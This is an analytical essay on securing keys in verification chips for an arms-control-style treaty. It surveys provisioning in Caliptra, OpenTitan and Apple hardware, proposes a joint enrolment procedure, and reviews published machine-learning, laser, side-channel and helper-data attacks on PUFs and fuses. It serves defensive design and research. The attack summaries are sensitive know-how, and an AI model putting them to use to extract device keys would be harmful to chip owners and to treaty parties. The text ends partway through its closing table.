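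Sanctum uses both a TRNG and a PUF, but an attacker who knows the output of either one can compute the key. The key is derived from s, which the TRNG generates. The PUF supplies e, so anyone who has read the PUF can subtract e from the public b and solve for s. A fab that recorded the PUF before enrolment could therefore compute the key even though s was fresh.

A safer combination would store a TRNG seed in fuses and hash it together with a PUF secret. An attacker would then need both, so photographing the fuses or reading the PUF at the fab would not be enough on its own. According to Lebedev and colleagues, Intel's patents for SGX describe a related idea, in which a PUF helps turn a fused value into the device's key.

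### Provisioning in deployed and open designs

Many designs follow DICE, a standard from the Trusted Computing Group. DICE starts with a Unique Device Secret (UDS). The chip mixes the UDS with a hash of the first software it loads to produce a Compound Device Identifier. That software then does the same for the next layer, so changing any layer changes all later keys. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* adopts these terms from the standard, and Sanctum derives its software keys similarly. A PUF could supply the UDS without changing any of the later steps.

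Before the A9 chip, Apple had a randomly generated secret fused into each chip at manufacture. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that since the A9, the Secure Enclave has generated the secret with its own TRNG, and software running entirely inside it has written the secret to the fuses, so Apple and its suppliers have no opportunity to see or store it. The encryption circuits use the secret directly, so even the Secure Enclave's operating system cannot read it, and debugging connections do not reach it. This is probably the most widely used protection against a manufacturer that might try to learn its chips' secrets, but outsiders have to take Apple's word that the chips and the factory software work as described.

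*Device Provisioning*, a published plan for the open-source security chip OpenTitan, does not rely on the foundry, or the separate company that packages and tests the chips, to keep device secrets. It allows two ways of generating those secrets. In the first, a secure machine on the factory floor generates them and sends them to the chip encrypted, which is still key injection. In the second, the chip generates them from its own source of randomness and exports only its public key. The secure machine signs a certificate for that key and sends a copy to a device registry, which buyers can use to check the chips they receive.

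OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes how the chip derives its identity from a root key in one-time memory, a second key in flash memory and a secret built into the circuit. The built-in secret is the same on every chip of a given revision, so a fab with the design could find it. The derivation also uses the chip's debug state and a hash of its permanent code. A chip with its debug connections open therefore has a different identity from the same chip with them closed, and cannot sign as the production version.

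Caliptra, from the open-hardware group CHIPS Alliance, is an open design for a security block inside data-centre chips. It uses DICE, and its UDS comes from a 512-bit seed in fuses. The manufacturer can have Caliptra's TRNG generate the seed or load one from an outside machine. A separate draft of the specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lists a third option, mixing TRNG output with a value supplied at the factory. A buyer who wants protection from a curious manufacturer has to know which option the manufacturer used, but can't tell from the public key.

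Even the TRNG option requires some trust. Caliptra writes the new seed to an address on the surrounding chip, and factory equipment then triggers fuse burning. The company that builds Caliptra into its product sets that address, and if it chose one that other circuits could read, it could copy the seed before the seed reached the fuses. The fuses hold the seed encrypted, but the decryption key is part of the circuit design and may be shared by every chip of that design.

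CHIPS Alliance's design also lets a buyer who suspects that the seed has been stolen burn 32 more random bytes into the chip, which then derives a new key that the thief cannot compute. The buyer must register this key in a way the thief cannot interfere with, because the thief can use the old key to vouch for a false one. In a treaty the buyer is the host, so the rival would also need to watch this step.

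### What a certificate leaves unproven

A certified public key is no evidence that a real chip holds the matching private key. If the host's factory delivers 1,000 verification chips but certifies 1,050 public keys, a program on an ordinary server can hold the private keys for the extra 50, and its signatures will pass every check. The host can do this even if the private keys of the 1,000 chips are perfectly secret.

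The open designs try to stop outsiders from inserting such keys. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone between the chip and the signing machine could submit their own key in place of the chip's. Caliptra 2.0 therefore attaches to each certificate request a code that the signing machine can check. OpenTitan does the same with a secret that the chip and the signing machine share.

These checks prove that a request came from something that had the shared secret. If a factory knows that secret, it can make a valid request for an imitation chip. Giving each chip another secret to protect the first would leave the same problem, because someone has to put that secret into the chip or certify it. OpenTitan explicitly assumes that the foundry and the test company will not collude to attack the authentication step. That may be reasonable for two competing businesses, but it is a poor assumption if both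 are in the host's territory.

Changing who signs the certificates helps only partly. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes three arrangements. A company can provision and certify its own chips, a vendor can do both for chips it sells on the open market, or a vendor can provision chips for a customer who certifies them on arrival. In the third, the vendor doesn't hold the certification key, but the customer still receives the certificate requests from the vendor and needs a way to match each one to a chip.

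Apple's AI servers are a useful precedent for physical checks. *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution in the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again using records from independent sources, while an observer from outside Apple watches. Only then does the server get a certificate for its keys, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls. But Apple hired the auditor and decides which servers to certify, whereas two rival states would each need a veto.

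### Enrolment with both states present

Two states could combine these methods in a joint enrolment, with the host and the rival both in the room for every step. Each state would bring its own reader and check the other's equipment.

1. **Select the chips.** Each state commits to a secret random number, for example by publishing its hash. They then reveal the numbers and add them to decide which chips to use. This stops the host from preparing a few altered chips and steering them to the sites where it plans to cheat. The states can also choose some chips to take apart. If 50 of 1,000 chips are altered and the states dismantle 60 at random, they have only about a 4% chance of picking none of the altered ones. This assumes that their experts can recognise an altered chip, and random selection is no help if the factory altered all of them.

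2. **Power on.** The states put one chip at a time in a shielded enclosure, with no network and a power supply that both have inspected. They check that the enrolment fuse is intact, then let the chip generate its key. The shielding prevents the chip from relaying questions to a computer elsewhere, and supervision prevents an operator from loading a key that an outside machine generated. It cannot show that nobody read the PUF earlier at the factory. A key drawn from a TRNG has an advantage here, because an honest chip has no key to read until this moment.

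3. **Read the public key.** Both states read the key directly from the chip and send it fresh random numbers to sign. This prevents anyone from substituting another key on the way to the register, and it confirms that the chip can use the private half. The states should also compare all the keys, since duplicates would reveal the practice that Parsovs found in Estonia. They should copy the helper data at the same time, in case someone later erases it.

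4. **Bind the key to the chip.** The states record each public key alongside a feature of the chip that is hard to copy, such as a reflective-particle tag or a detailed image of its surface. This stops the host from enrolling a genuine chip and installing a different one, and from listing keys that have no chip. A serial number isn't enough, because a forger can print it on another package. OpenTitan allows the maker to encode a chip's wafer and position in its digital identifier, but software can copy that too.

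5. **Disable test access.** The states permanently close the connections that factories use to examine the chip's circuits, and then try to use them. This stops someone from attaching a tester later and reading the PUF or the stored seed.

6. **Publish the register.** Both states sign a list with every public key and its chip's identifying image. Neither can then add an imitation chip or quietly remove a real one, and publishing the list prevents either state from showing different versions to different people. Any later change would need both signatures. Apple's servers use a similar safeguard for software, since the company publishes a fingerprint of each version in a log from which it cannot delete entries undetected.

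The order of the steps leaves test connections open while the chip generates its key. The states would have to control everything attached to those connections, or use a chip that cuts them off from the key circuits before it generates anything. Caliptra cuts off some of this access. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the factory finishes its circuit tests and moves the chip to a manufacturing state with no circuit-test access and limited debug access before the chip gets its seed and requests a certificate. The factory then moves the chip to its production state.

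Closing the connections may not be permanent, either. Caliptra has a separate mode for returned chips that reopens test and debug access. The factory programs the password-like token for entering this mode while testing the chip, and anyone who knows the token might be able to reopen a verification chip years later. The states would therefore want a version that lacks this mode or destroys its keys before opening the connections, and they would have to accept that they could never fully examine a faulty chip.

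The inspectors would need to repeat some of these steps on later visits. To confirm that an installed chip is the one in the register, they would compare its tag with the recorded image, disconnect it from the host's equipment and have it sign a new random number. If the chip stayed connected, the host could leave the genuine chip in place as a decoy while a server elsewhere answered with a different registered key.

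Joint enrolment would be slow but manageable. At one minute per chip, a single station would need about 167 hours to enrol 10,000 chips, or just over four 40-hour weeks. Every replacement for a dead chip would also need joint enrolment, so the states would probably enrol spares in the first session and store them under joint seal.

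## Predicting PUF responses with machine learning

Joint enrolment can tie a public key to one piece of silicon, but a forger doesn't need the silicon if a program can predict how its PUF will respond. Researchers first predicted PUF responses this way in 2005, for the arbiter PUF, which races two signals through a chain of switches. They have since broken most of the strong PUFs proposed to replace it. PUFs that make keys mostly escape these attacks.

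### Why an arbiter PUF is easy to learn

A 64-stage arbiter PUF accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, but just 65 numbers determine all its responses. Let D be the time, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second), by which the upper signal leads the lower one. Each stage adds a fixed amount to this lead: aᵢ if the challenge bit is 0 and the signals go straight, or bᵢ if the bit is 1 and they swap paths. A swap also reverses the sign of the existing lead, because the signal that was ahead on the upper path is now ahead on the lower one. So

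Dᵢ = Dᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ if the bit is 0, and Dᵢ = −Dᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ if the bit is 1.

Let sᵢ be +1 for a 0 bit and −1 for a 1 bit. For a chain of two stages, substituting the first stage into the second gives

D₂ = w₁s₁s₂ + w₂s₂ + w₃,

where w₁ = (a₁ − b₁)/2, w₂ = (a₁ + b₁ + a₂ − b₂)/2 and w₃ = (a₂ + b₂)/2. These three weights are fixed by the chip's delays. The features s₁s₂ and s₂ depend only on the challenge, so anyone can compute them. The response is 1 if D₂ is positive and 0 if it is negative. A chain of k stages has k + 1 weights and follows the same pattern.

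Suppose a₁ = 5, b₁ = −1, a₂ = −2 and b₂ = 4. The weights are then 3, −1 and 1.

| Challenge | s₁s₂ | s₂ | D₂ = 3s₁s₂ − s₂ + 1 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 1 |
| 01 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| 11 | +1 | −1 | 5 | 1 |

An attacker sees only the responses, but each one constrains the weights. The first row, for example, means w₁ + w₂ + w₃ is positive. The first three rows don't determine the fourth response, but they make a 1 more likely. If the weights are independent and equally variable, an attacker who predicts a 1 will be right slightly more than 70% of the time. This is consistent with an equivalent example in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026). On a longer chain, each further challenge–response pair rules out more combinations of weights.

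Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, found the weights with logistic regression. This method starts with random weights, uses them to estimate the probability of each observed response, and adjusts them repeatedly to make the observed responses more likely. On a PC worth less than 1,000 euros, it learned a simulated 64-stage PUF to 95% accuracy from 640 pairs in a hundredth of a second. The number of pairs needed is roughly

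N ≈ 0.5 × (k + 1)/ε,

where ε is the share of wrong predictions. Doubling the number of stages therefore squares the number of possible challenges but only doubles the attacker's work in collecting pairs. An accuracy of 95% is enough to impersonate a chip, because a real arbiter PUF itself changes about 5% of its responses when the temperature shifts by 45 °C. The team later confirmed its results on real chips.

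### Hiding the races behind an XOR

Designers tried to hide the result of each race with the XOR arbiter PUF, which sends one challenge through several chains and releases only the XOR of their outputs. The XOR is 1 if an odd number of chains gave a 1, so a single response does not determine the output of any one chain. The formula becomes the sign of a product of weighted sums, one per chain, and multiplying it out for six 64-stage chains would give about 83 million weights.

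Rührmair and colleagues instead fitted the product directly, which takes only 6 × 65 = 390 weights for six chains. But the search often got stuck on a wrong combination and had to restart, so the computing time rose from under four minutes for four chains to two hours for five and 31 hours for six. This suggested that a designer could stay ahead by adding chains, up to a point. Each added chain makes the PUF less reliable, because noise that flips one chain's output also flips the XOR.

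Becker's 2015 paper *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* used that noise to break the design. The attack sends each challenge several times and records how often the response changes. A chain's output tends to flip when its two signals arrive almost together (D is close to zero). The XOR hides the value of each chain's output but passes on every flip. An attacker can therefore guess the weights of one chain, work out which challenges would bring its D close to zero, and check whether those challenges have unstable responses. Flips in the other chains weaken the match but don't hide it.

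An evolutionary algorithm generates many sets of weights, keeps those that best match the pattern of instability, and varies them until they describe one chain accurately. Each run looks for only one chain, and further runs find the others, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of chains. Becker broke a simulated PUF with 32 chains, which was already useless in practice because it repeated its responses only 64% of the time. More reliable chains make the attack somewhat harder. When he raised the reliability of each chain from 98% to 99.8%, breaking eight chains took 2.5 million pairs instead of 300,000, and 17 hours instead of three.

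Becker also cloned a commercial radio tag that costs a few cents in bulk and is sold for uses such as protecting medicines against counterfeiting. The tag runs four shuffled versions of each challenge through one 64-stage chain and releases the XOR of the results. He collected 1,024 challenge-response pairs in 172 milliseconds, which an attacker could do from about five centimetres away while the tag was in someone's back pocket. A laptop then learned the weights in about 40 seconds. The model predicted 85.8% of responses correctly, almost the rate at which a tag gave the same response when a challenge was repeated. He loaded the model onto a card emulator that cost less than 25 dollars, and the vendor's test software accepted the emulator as genuine.

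### The interpose PUF and neural networks

Researchers designed the interpose PUF to resist the known attacks. It has two layers of XORed chains, and the upper layer's output becomes an extra bit in the middle of the lower layer's challenge. An attacker doesn't know this bit, so fitting the lower layer directly seemed impossible. The extra bit also defeated Becker's attack in its original form.

Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues (2020), in *Splitting the Interpose PUF*, guessed the hidden bit at random. For about half of all challenges the bit doesn't affect the response, and for the rest a random guess is right half the time, so about 75% of the guessed training data is consistent with the true lower layer. From this data, logistic regression learned the lower layer with an accuracy much higher than 75%. They then used the lower-layer model to infer the hidden bit for about half of the challenges,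 and trained a model of the upper layer on those bits. Alternating between the layers improves both models.

The table compares the results. In the interpose rows, the first number is the number of chains in the upper layer and the second is the number in the lower one. The times come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Simulated design | Attack | Pairs | Accuracy | Time |
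|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 2,555 | 99% | 0.13 seconds |
| XOR of 6, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
| XOR of 8, 128 stages | Becker | 300,000 | 95% | 3.3 hours |
| XOR of 32, 128 stages | Becker | 2 million | 84% | 60 hours |
| Interpose 1 + 7, 64 stages | Wisiol and colleagues | 20 million | Over 95% | 20 hours |
| Interpose 8 + 8, 64 stages | Wisiol and colleagues | 150 million | Over 95% | 11 days |
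| Interpose 1 + 9, 64 stages | Wisiol and colleagues | 750 million | Over 95% | 8 weeks |

At a million responses per second, an attacker who holds the chip can collect even 750 million challenge-response pairs in 12.5 minutes.

Neural networks need less knowledge of the circuit than these tailored attacks. Wisiol and colleagues used a standard neural network on five variants of the interpose PUF and broke every size they tried, taking between 16 minutes and three days. Later attacks needed less data for some designs. According to Fei and colleagues, a neural-network attack from 2022 needed 20 million pairs to predict an XOR of seven chains with over 90% accuracy, while an attack from 2024 needed 2.4 million.

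### How the defences have fared

One defence is to prevent the attacker from sending the same challenge twice, for example by having the chip and the verifier each choose part of it. This stops the basic reliability attack. But the verifier can no longer look up a recorded response, so it usually needs a software model of the PUF, and anyone with that model can impersonate the chip. The radio tags also had this weakness, because each tag stored its delay values in encrypted form for authorised readers to decrypt.

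Another defence is the controlled PUF, which releases only a hash of several responses. Rührmair and colleagues accept that this blocks modelling by anyone who cannot probe the signals inside the chip. But a hash needs error-free input, so the chip has to publish helper data for correcting errors. That data can reveal which responses are unstable, and that is all a reliability attack needs. *On the Pitfalls of using Arbiter-PUFs as Building Blocks* (Becker, 2014) had already attacked such systems. In any case, a chip that can correct errors and compute a hash has most of what it needs to make an ordinary key pair instead.

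Wisiol and colleagues judge that an interpose PUF with 512 stages and 1 + 10 or 1 + 12 chains is well beyond what their attack can break. It would need about 25,000 logic gates, which is too many for a cheap tag but not for a server chip. They also estimate that a 64-stage version with 1 + 12 chains would be only 72% reliable. Later researchers found ways to make reliability attacks work on the interpose design.

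Newer constructions have survived so far mainly because few people have attacked them. The survey by Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi includes a 2025 PUF made from randomly arranged nanowires, whose responses AI attacks predicted with less than 62% accuracy. This is weaker evidence of security than it seems because, as Fei and colleagues point out, accuracy typically stays between 50% and 60% while an attack is failing and then jumps above 90% once it works. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) therefore recommends that designers also report how many challenge-response pairs an attack needs to reach a given accuracy.

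Fei and colleagues tried to measure security without training a model. They simulated a million random PUFs of each design, grouped those that gave the same responses to the observed challenges, and checked how much each group agreed on new challenges. They found a small bias after observing a single challenge-response pair, even in the configurable tristate PUF, which switches between several types of circuit. Nobody had broken this design by January 2026, but they conclude that it is not secure.

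That conclusion is too strong. With enough pairs, a good cipher also has only one key that fits the data, but nobody can find that key in a reasonable time. The method also becomes less reliable as the number of pairs grows. With 20 pairs there are about a million possible response patterns, so a group may contain only two simulated chips, which often agree by chance. The result is better read as a warning that the design leaks some information than as proof that the design is broken.

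Wisiol and colleagues compare strong PUFs to ciphers, which also have no unconditional proof of security and are trusted because they have withstood attacks. But the leading ciphers have withstood attacks for decades, while the interpose PUF was broken after about two years.

### Why key generation mostly escapes

All these attacks learn from challenge–response pairs, and a PUF that generates a key doesn't reveal any. The chip error-corrects and hashes the PUF's bits internally, and outputs only the public key and the helper data. Attackers can't use signatures instead, because signature schemes are designed to keep the private key secret even from someone who has a very large number of signatures.

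An SRAM PUF also has no shared parameters like the arbiter's weights. In an arbiter PUF, the same few delays affect every response, so each response helps to predict the rest. Each SRAM bit comes from the mismatch in its own cell, so if the cells are independent, an attacker who learned a thousand bits would still have to guess the next one. Rührmair and colleagues say that purely numerical modelling is irrelevant to weak PUFs with a single fixed challenge, but that this does not make such PUFs more secure overall, since other attacks remain.

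The successful attacks on strong PUFs are therefore another good reason to reject designs in which the rival checks the chip by sending challenges directly to its PUF, but they are not a reason to reject a PUF for a verification chip's key.

### Where a model could still find a key

A test interface can supply the missing training examples. With SRAM, a tester who can read the cells doesn't need to predict anything. With an arbiter PUF, the key may come from a few fixed challenges, as in the AEGIS processor. If only those challenges were blocked during testing, a few hundred responses to others would still be enough to build a model with 95% accuracy. The model's predictions for the key's challenges would be like another noisy reading of the PUF, and the public helper data would correct most or all of the errors. Ring oscillators have the same problem if a tester can choose which two to compare,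 because enough comparisons reveal their order by speed. The interface therefore has to block every challenge, not just those that make the key.

Reusing helper data is also more dangerous with an arbiter PUF than with SRAM. Repeated enrolments reveal which bits are unstable. In SRAM, this is harmless if the cells are unbiased and independent. In an arbiter PUF, an unstable bit comes from a close race, and an attacker can use that to work out the delays that determine all the bits.

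The hardest exception to rule out is correlation that only the fab can see, such as patterns that repeat from wafer to wafer. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi review machine-learning methods that identify an SRAM chip's manufacturer, or whether the chip is new or aged, from its start-up values. Identifying a manufacturer is far easier than predicting a key, but its success means the values are not purely random. A fab could read the start-up values of thousands of chips it never sells, record each chip's position on its wafer, and train a model to predict the values of a chip it never powered on.

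Such a model could weaken the key even with low accuracy. Suppose it predicts each cell correctly 55% of the time, and the chip uses the fifteen-cell repetition code described earlier. For each block, the fab picks whichever of the two possible readings agrees with more of its predictions. If the prediction errors are independent, it picks correctly 65% of the time, so a 128-bit key has only about 79 bits of min-entropy against the fab. At 60% accuracy, about 44 bits remain, the same as with a 60% bias, but the cells could look unbiased to everyone else.

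Because the PUF compares adjacent components, these predictions should be difficult. But outsiders can't easily check how accurate a fab's model would be, since they don't have its data. The two states could sacrifice some chips from neighbouring positions, and from the same position on different wafers, to test whether one chip's start-up values help to predict another's. They would need the fab's position records and would have to trust them.

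## Reading the key by physical measurement

A key that no program can predict may still be readable with the right instrument. Bellemare notes that researchers have already read some PUFs without altering them. PUF designers usually claim that examining a PUF closely enough to learn its secret will disturb its structure and irreversibly destroy the key, and Flashbots lists this among the claims that support the technology. If this were true, a host could not learn a verification chip's key even with the best laboratory in the country. Bellemare treats it as an ideal, and Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues write in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that tamper evidence is "generally assumed and seldom verified".

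Even if the claim were true, it would cover only the PUF cells. The secret passes from the cells through the error correction to the signing circuit, and an attacker needs to capture it only once. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* makes this point about circuits that a PUF-derived key unlocks. They are only as secure as their weakest part, so a sound PUF doesn't protect them if the key leaks on its way to the hardware that uses it.

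### Why opening a chip leaves the PUF intact

A chip's transistors occupy a thin layer at the front of a slice of silicon, just under the metal wiring. Most of the slice only provides support, so an attacker can grind it away from the back. Helfmeier and colleagues report that removing as much as 99% of the thickness does not change an SRAM PUF's response. Silicon is also transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about one micrometre, so a microscope can look at the transistors from behind while the chip runs. Chip companies use such microscopes to find faults in their products.

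Ring oscillators are just as robust. In *No Place to Hide*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues cite fault-analysis research in which removing the package and thinning the silicon had a negligible effect on the rings' speeds. They knew of only two types of PUF that experiments had shown to be tamper-evident against fully invasive attacks: optical PUFs, such as Pappu's block of bubbles, and PUFs that measure a protective coating on the chip.

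Making a PUF more reliable also makes it less sensitive to tampering. The PUFKY key generator can correct a 13% error rate, so it would also correct a 5% error rate caused by a grinding machine. Helfmeier and colleagues see a basic conflict between robust circuits and tamper-evident ones. This conflict is especially awkward for a verification chip, which has to keep the same key for years in a hot server.

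### Reading the PUF cells

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF, although PUFs are meant to be unclonable. They modified a second chip with a focused ion beam, which can cut microscopic structures. *Invasive PUF Analysis*, a set of slides by the same group (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013), shows that they worked from the back of the chip and disconnected selected transistors so that the cells started with the values they wanted. The copy gave the same response as the original, and its memory still worked fully.

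To get the key, though, the host only has to read the original. A physical copy would help only if inspectors asked to see a chip, and then the host would also need a copy of the chip's tag.

The same researchers read start-up patterns with a laser. The beam warms one spot at a time, which produces a tiny voltage in the transistor there. The effect on the chip's current depends on whether that transistor is on or off, so a scan reveals the stored bits. Helfmeier and colleagues recovered the full response of an SRAM PUF on a 180-nanometre microcontroller this way. Overwriting the pattern immediately after use adds almost no overhead and leaves less time to read it, but they point out that an attacker can disable the surrounding logic without disturbing the cells.

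An attacker can measure the delays inside an arbiter PUF by timing the few infrared photons its transistors emit when they switch. Tajik, Dietz and colleagues did this in *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs*, using a 180-nanometre programmable chip that held an eight-stage PUF. They repeated each challenge 50 million times, which took 12.5 seconds, and measured delays to within about 6 picoseconds. The equipment cost about 30,000 euros, and the chip kept working after they had thinned and polished its back. For one new challenge, they predicted a difference of 195 picoseconds between the two paths and measured 199. A 64-stage version of their design would need 130 measurements, or about 27 minutes.

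This method does not need the PUF's responses, so it also threatens PUFs that generate keys. Tajik and colleagues could also see the challenge bits in the pattern of light. XORing several chains does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can measure each chain before the XOR. However, Tajik's test circuit had no arbiter at the end and was made in an old 180-nanometre process. Circuits emit fewer photons at lower voltages, and Lohrke and colleagues think the method takes far more effort below 60 nanometres.

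They used reflected laser light instead. The voltage on a transistor slightly changes how much infrared light it reflects, so the reflected beam varies with the signal inside. On a 60-nanometre FPGA, they measured the speed of a ring oscillator while it ran. The laser slightly disturbed the ring, and raising its power from 60% to 73% of the maximum shifted the speed by about 0.15%. But an attacker only needs to know which of two rings is faster, and can light both equally so that the laser affects them similarly. As a defence, which they did not test, they suggest scattering rings of nearly equal speed across the chip and raising an alarm if those in one area drift together.

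Oxide-breakdown PUFs are almost perfectly reliable, but an attacker can read them with the power off. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Oxide-Breakdown-Based PUF*, Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues had a laboratory strip the metal layers from a 28-nanometre chip and scan it with an electron microscope. The contacts of transistors with a broken insulating layer looked darker, although the PUF's designers had claimed that broken and intact layers look the same. A program that compared the two transistors in each cell got 1,503 of 1,504 bits right. It could also mark seven cells as doubtful, including the one it got wrong, so an attacker would have at most 2⁷, or 128, keys to try.

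The method destroys the chip, but by then the attacker has the key and can use it to produce signatures on a server. The result comes from a single sample, and the method needs metal contacts on both transistors of a cell. A layout without those contacts might resist it but would require a redesign.

Keys in one-time memory have a similar weakness. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) describes using a focused ion beam to read antifuses, which store a bit by breaking an insulating layer. Manufacturers had sold this memory as highly secure. The programme of the security conference Recon (2025) identifies the chip as the RP2350, a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. The simple form of the attack reveals only the OR of two neighbouring rows, which is 0 if both bits are 0 and 1 otherwise. If both rows are random, about 96 bits of a 128-bit key remain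 uncertain, each with a two-thirds chance of being 1. An attacker who tried the most likely keys first would typically need around 2⁸⁶ guesses, far fewer than 2¹²⁸ but probably still too many even for a state. A designer could store the inverse of the key in the neighbouring row, so that the OR is always 1. This doubles the memory needed and protects only against the simple form of the attack.

An SRAM or ring-oscillator PUF is harder to read than these memories because the attacker has to keep the chip running under the microscope, but the attack is still possible.

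### Attacking the error correction

A circuit's power consumption and the radio waves it emits depend slightly on the data it handles. Measuring them to learn a secret is called side-channel analysis, and it usually leaves the chip unharmed. In *Side-Channel Analysis of PUFs and Fuzzy Extractors*, Merli, Schuster and colleagues (2011) used it to extract a PUF-derived key from a fuzzy extractor on an FPGA. Attacks on software decoders, which date from 2010, measure power consumption at the start of decoding, when the processor loads the PUF bits. In *Side-Channel Analysis and Countermeasures for Physical Unclonable Functions*, Tebelmann (2023) examines ring-based PUFs and BCH decoders, which PUFKY also uses.

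The first step of error correction is a convenient target because the chip XORs its secret reading with the public helper data. An attacker who can change the helper data can measure the chip's power use while it combines the same secret with many known values. Averaging thousands of these measurements reveals very small differences in power use.

Designers can counter this with masking, which mixes a secret with fresh random numbers before the chip works on it. Error-correcting codes make this easy, because the XOR of two codewords is normally another codeword. Without masking, the decoder would receive c XOR e, where c is the secret codeword and e marks the errors. To mask c, the chip picks a random codeword r and gives the decoder c XOR r XOR e. The decoder finds the same errors, and the chip then removes r. This adds one random number and one encoding per start. Masking doesn't hide the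 errors, which is a particular problem with an arbiter PUF.

An attacker can also recover a key without measuring power, by altering the helper data. *Key-recovery Attacks on Various RO PUF Constructions via Helper Data Manipulation* (Delvaux and Verbauwhede, 2013) reports that several published ring-oscillator designs are vulnerable to partial or full key recovery. Suppose the helper data in a simplified design lists which two rings produce each key bit, and an attacker swaps the entries for bits 1 and 2. If the two bits are equal, nothing changes, but if they differ, the chip has two extra errors to correct and fails to start more often. Comparing the first bit of a 128-bit key with each of the other 127 leaves two possible keys, and the attacker can use the chip's public key to tell which is right. The attacker only has to restart the chip many times, which does not destroy it.

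Delvaux (2013) found a similar weakness in key generators that match patterns of PUF bits instead of using an error-correcting code. He demonstrated it on a 65-nanometre PUF that XORs four arbiter chains. Recovering the full key depended on some details of the design, and he proposed a simple fix.

The usual defence, hashing the helper data into the key, offers less protection than it appears to. One version has a security proof, but it cannot correct as many errors as a real PUF produces. If a designer relaxes that version's strict limit on errors, altered helper data can again reveal the key.

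A verification chip can do better by rejecting altered helper data before it reads the PUF. The two states could sign the helper data at joint enrolment, and the chip would check both signatures at each start. Alternatively, the chip could hash the data and compare the result with a 256-bit hash stored in fuses. Either check should take milliseconds and uses no secret that could leak. It would also stop an attacker from varying the helper data for power analysis. An attacker might use a well-timed voltage pulse to make the chip skip the check, so the chip should perform it at least twice.

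### Catching the key in use

Once a chip has rebuilt its key from a PUF, the register holding that key leaks in the same way as one holding an injected key. Bellemare points out that neither Intel's SGX nor the PUF-based Sanctum processor protects its attestation key against power analysis. He thinks it is reasonable to assume that someone with physical access could extract the key and forge attestations.

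Sanctum limits the exposure by erasing the device's private key after one signature at each start. But the host controls the power, so it can restart a chip that starts in 2.4 seconds up to 36,000 times a day, and each restart gives the attacker another measurement of the same key. If the chip waited a minute before reading its PUF, the attacker would get fewer than 1,440 measurements a day. The chip would produce no reports during that minute, which a verifier could easily tolerate.

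Masking can also protect the signature. The chip splits the key into random shares, for example r and k XOR r, and computes on the shares without joining them. Either share alone is a random number, and the chip chooses new shares each time. With n shares, simple operations take n times the work and multiplications take roughly n² times. Three shares would make multiplication take about nine times the work, which is acceptable for a chip that signs only a few reports an hour. Bellemare notes that hardware masking can be provably secure but is impossible to change after manufacture, while software masking is easy to change but not secure in practice. Both need a good source of random numbers.

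An attacker can also disturb the chip while it signs and learn about the key from the faulty result. To defend against this, the chip computes the signature twice and releases it only if the results agree. That takes about twice the time or twice the circuitry.

Masking works because an attacker who measures power sees only a blurred combination of the shares. Its security proofs typically assume that an attacker can observe only a limited number of wires at once. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) questions this assumption, because a laser image can show the contents of many registers at once, including every share. Lohrke and colleagues had already imaged key registers on their 60-nanometre FPGA, and could see an encrypted key, the PUF key that decrypts it and the resulting secret key, although these were 8-bit test keys in known positions.

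Such an image requires the data to stay still, so a chip can try to detect a stopped clock or a change in voltage and erase its secrets. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) defeated this defence on 28-nanometre FPGAs by lowering the supply voltage so quickly that the logic stopped before the sensors could respond, while the registers kept their contents. They then recovered secret bits in a single measurement, either with a laser or by sending radio-frequency signals into the power supply and analysing the reflections.

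The radio-frequency method does not require opening the chip. Keeping the key in a register only briefly gives less protection, because the attacker can freeze the chip while the key is there. Mitard and colleagues discuss countermeasures, but many require changes outside the chip or do not suit existing hardware.

Other common protections also have gaps. A metal mesh over the front of a chip doesn't block light from the back. Lohrke and colleagues expect ordinary silicon light sensors to miss their laser, because its wavelength is too long to release charge in silicon.

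An attacker also has to find the key among billions of transistors. Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues automated this search in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021). They loaded known random keys into a practice chip, took a laser image each time, and trained a neural network to predict the keys from the images, without needing to know the chip's layout. For a key memory on a 20-nanometre FPGA, 150 images collected in five hours were enough to locate every key bit. They tested 50 of the bits on a larger set of images, and most training runs predicted them perfectly.

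They did not attack a second chip. They expected differences between chips to matter less than the noise between measurements, which is plausible but unproven. The "20-nanometre" label is misleading, because each memory cell measured about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres. The laser spot in similar equipment used by Lohrke and colleagues covers about one square micrometre, which is far larger than an ordinary memory cell on a modern process.

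*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that optical probing is hard on advanced chips because of this limit on resolution and the difficulty of finding the right gates, and that designers can hide key gates in a compact layout. Lohrke and colleagues, however, cite special lenses that improve resolution two- to threefold and can already pick out single transistors at 14 nanometres. A small process therefore gives useful protection for now, but perhaps not for the ten or more years that a treaty might last.

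The table compares the main experiments.

| Target | Chip | Equipment and effort | Result | Did the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM start-up pattern (Helfmeier and colleagues) | Microcontroller, 180 nm | Heating laser | Full response | Yes |
| Arbiter delays (Tajik and colleagues) | Programmable logic, 180 nm | Photon detector, 12.5 seconds per challenge | Delays of all 8 stages | Yes |
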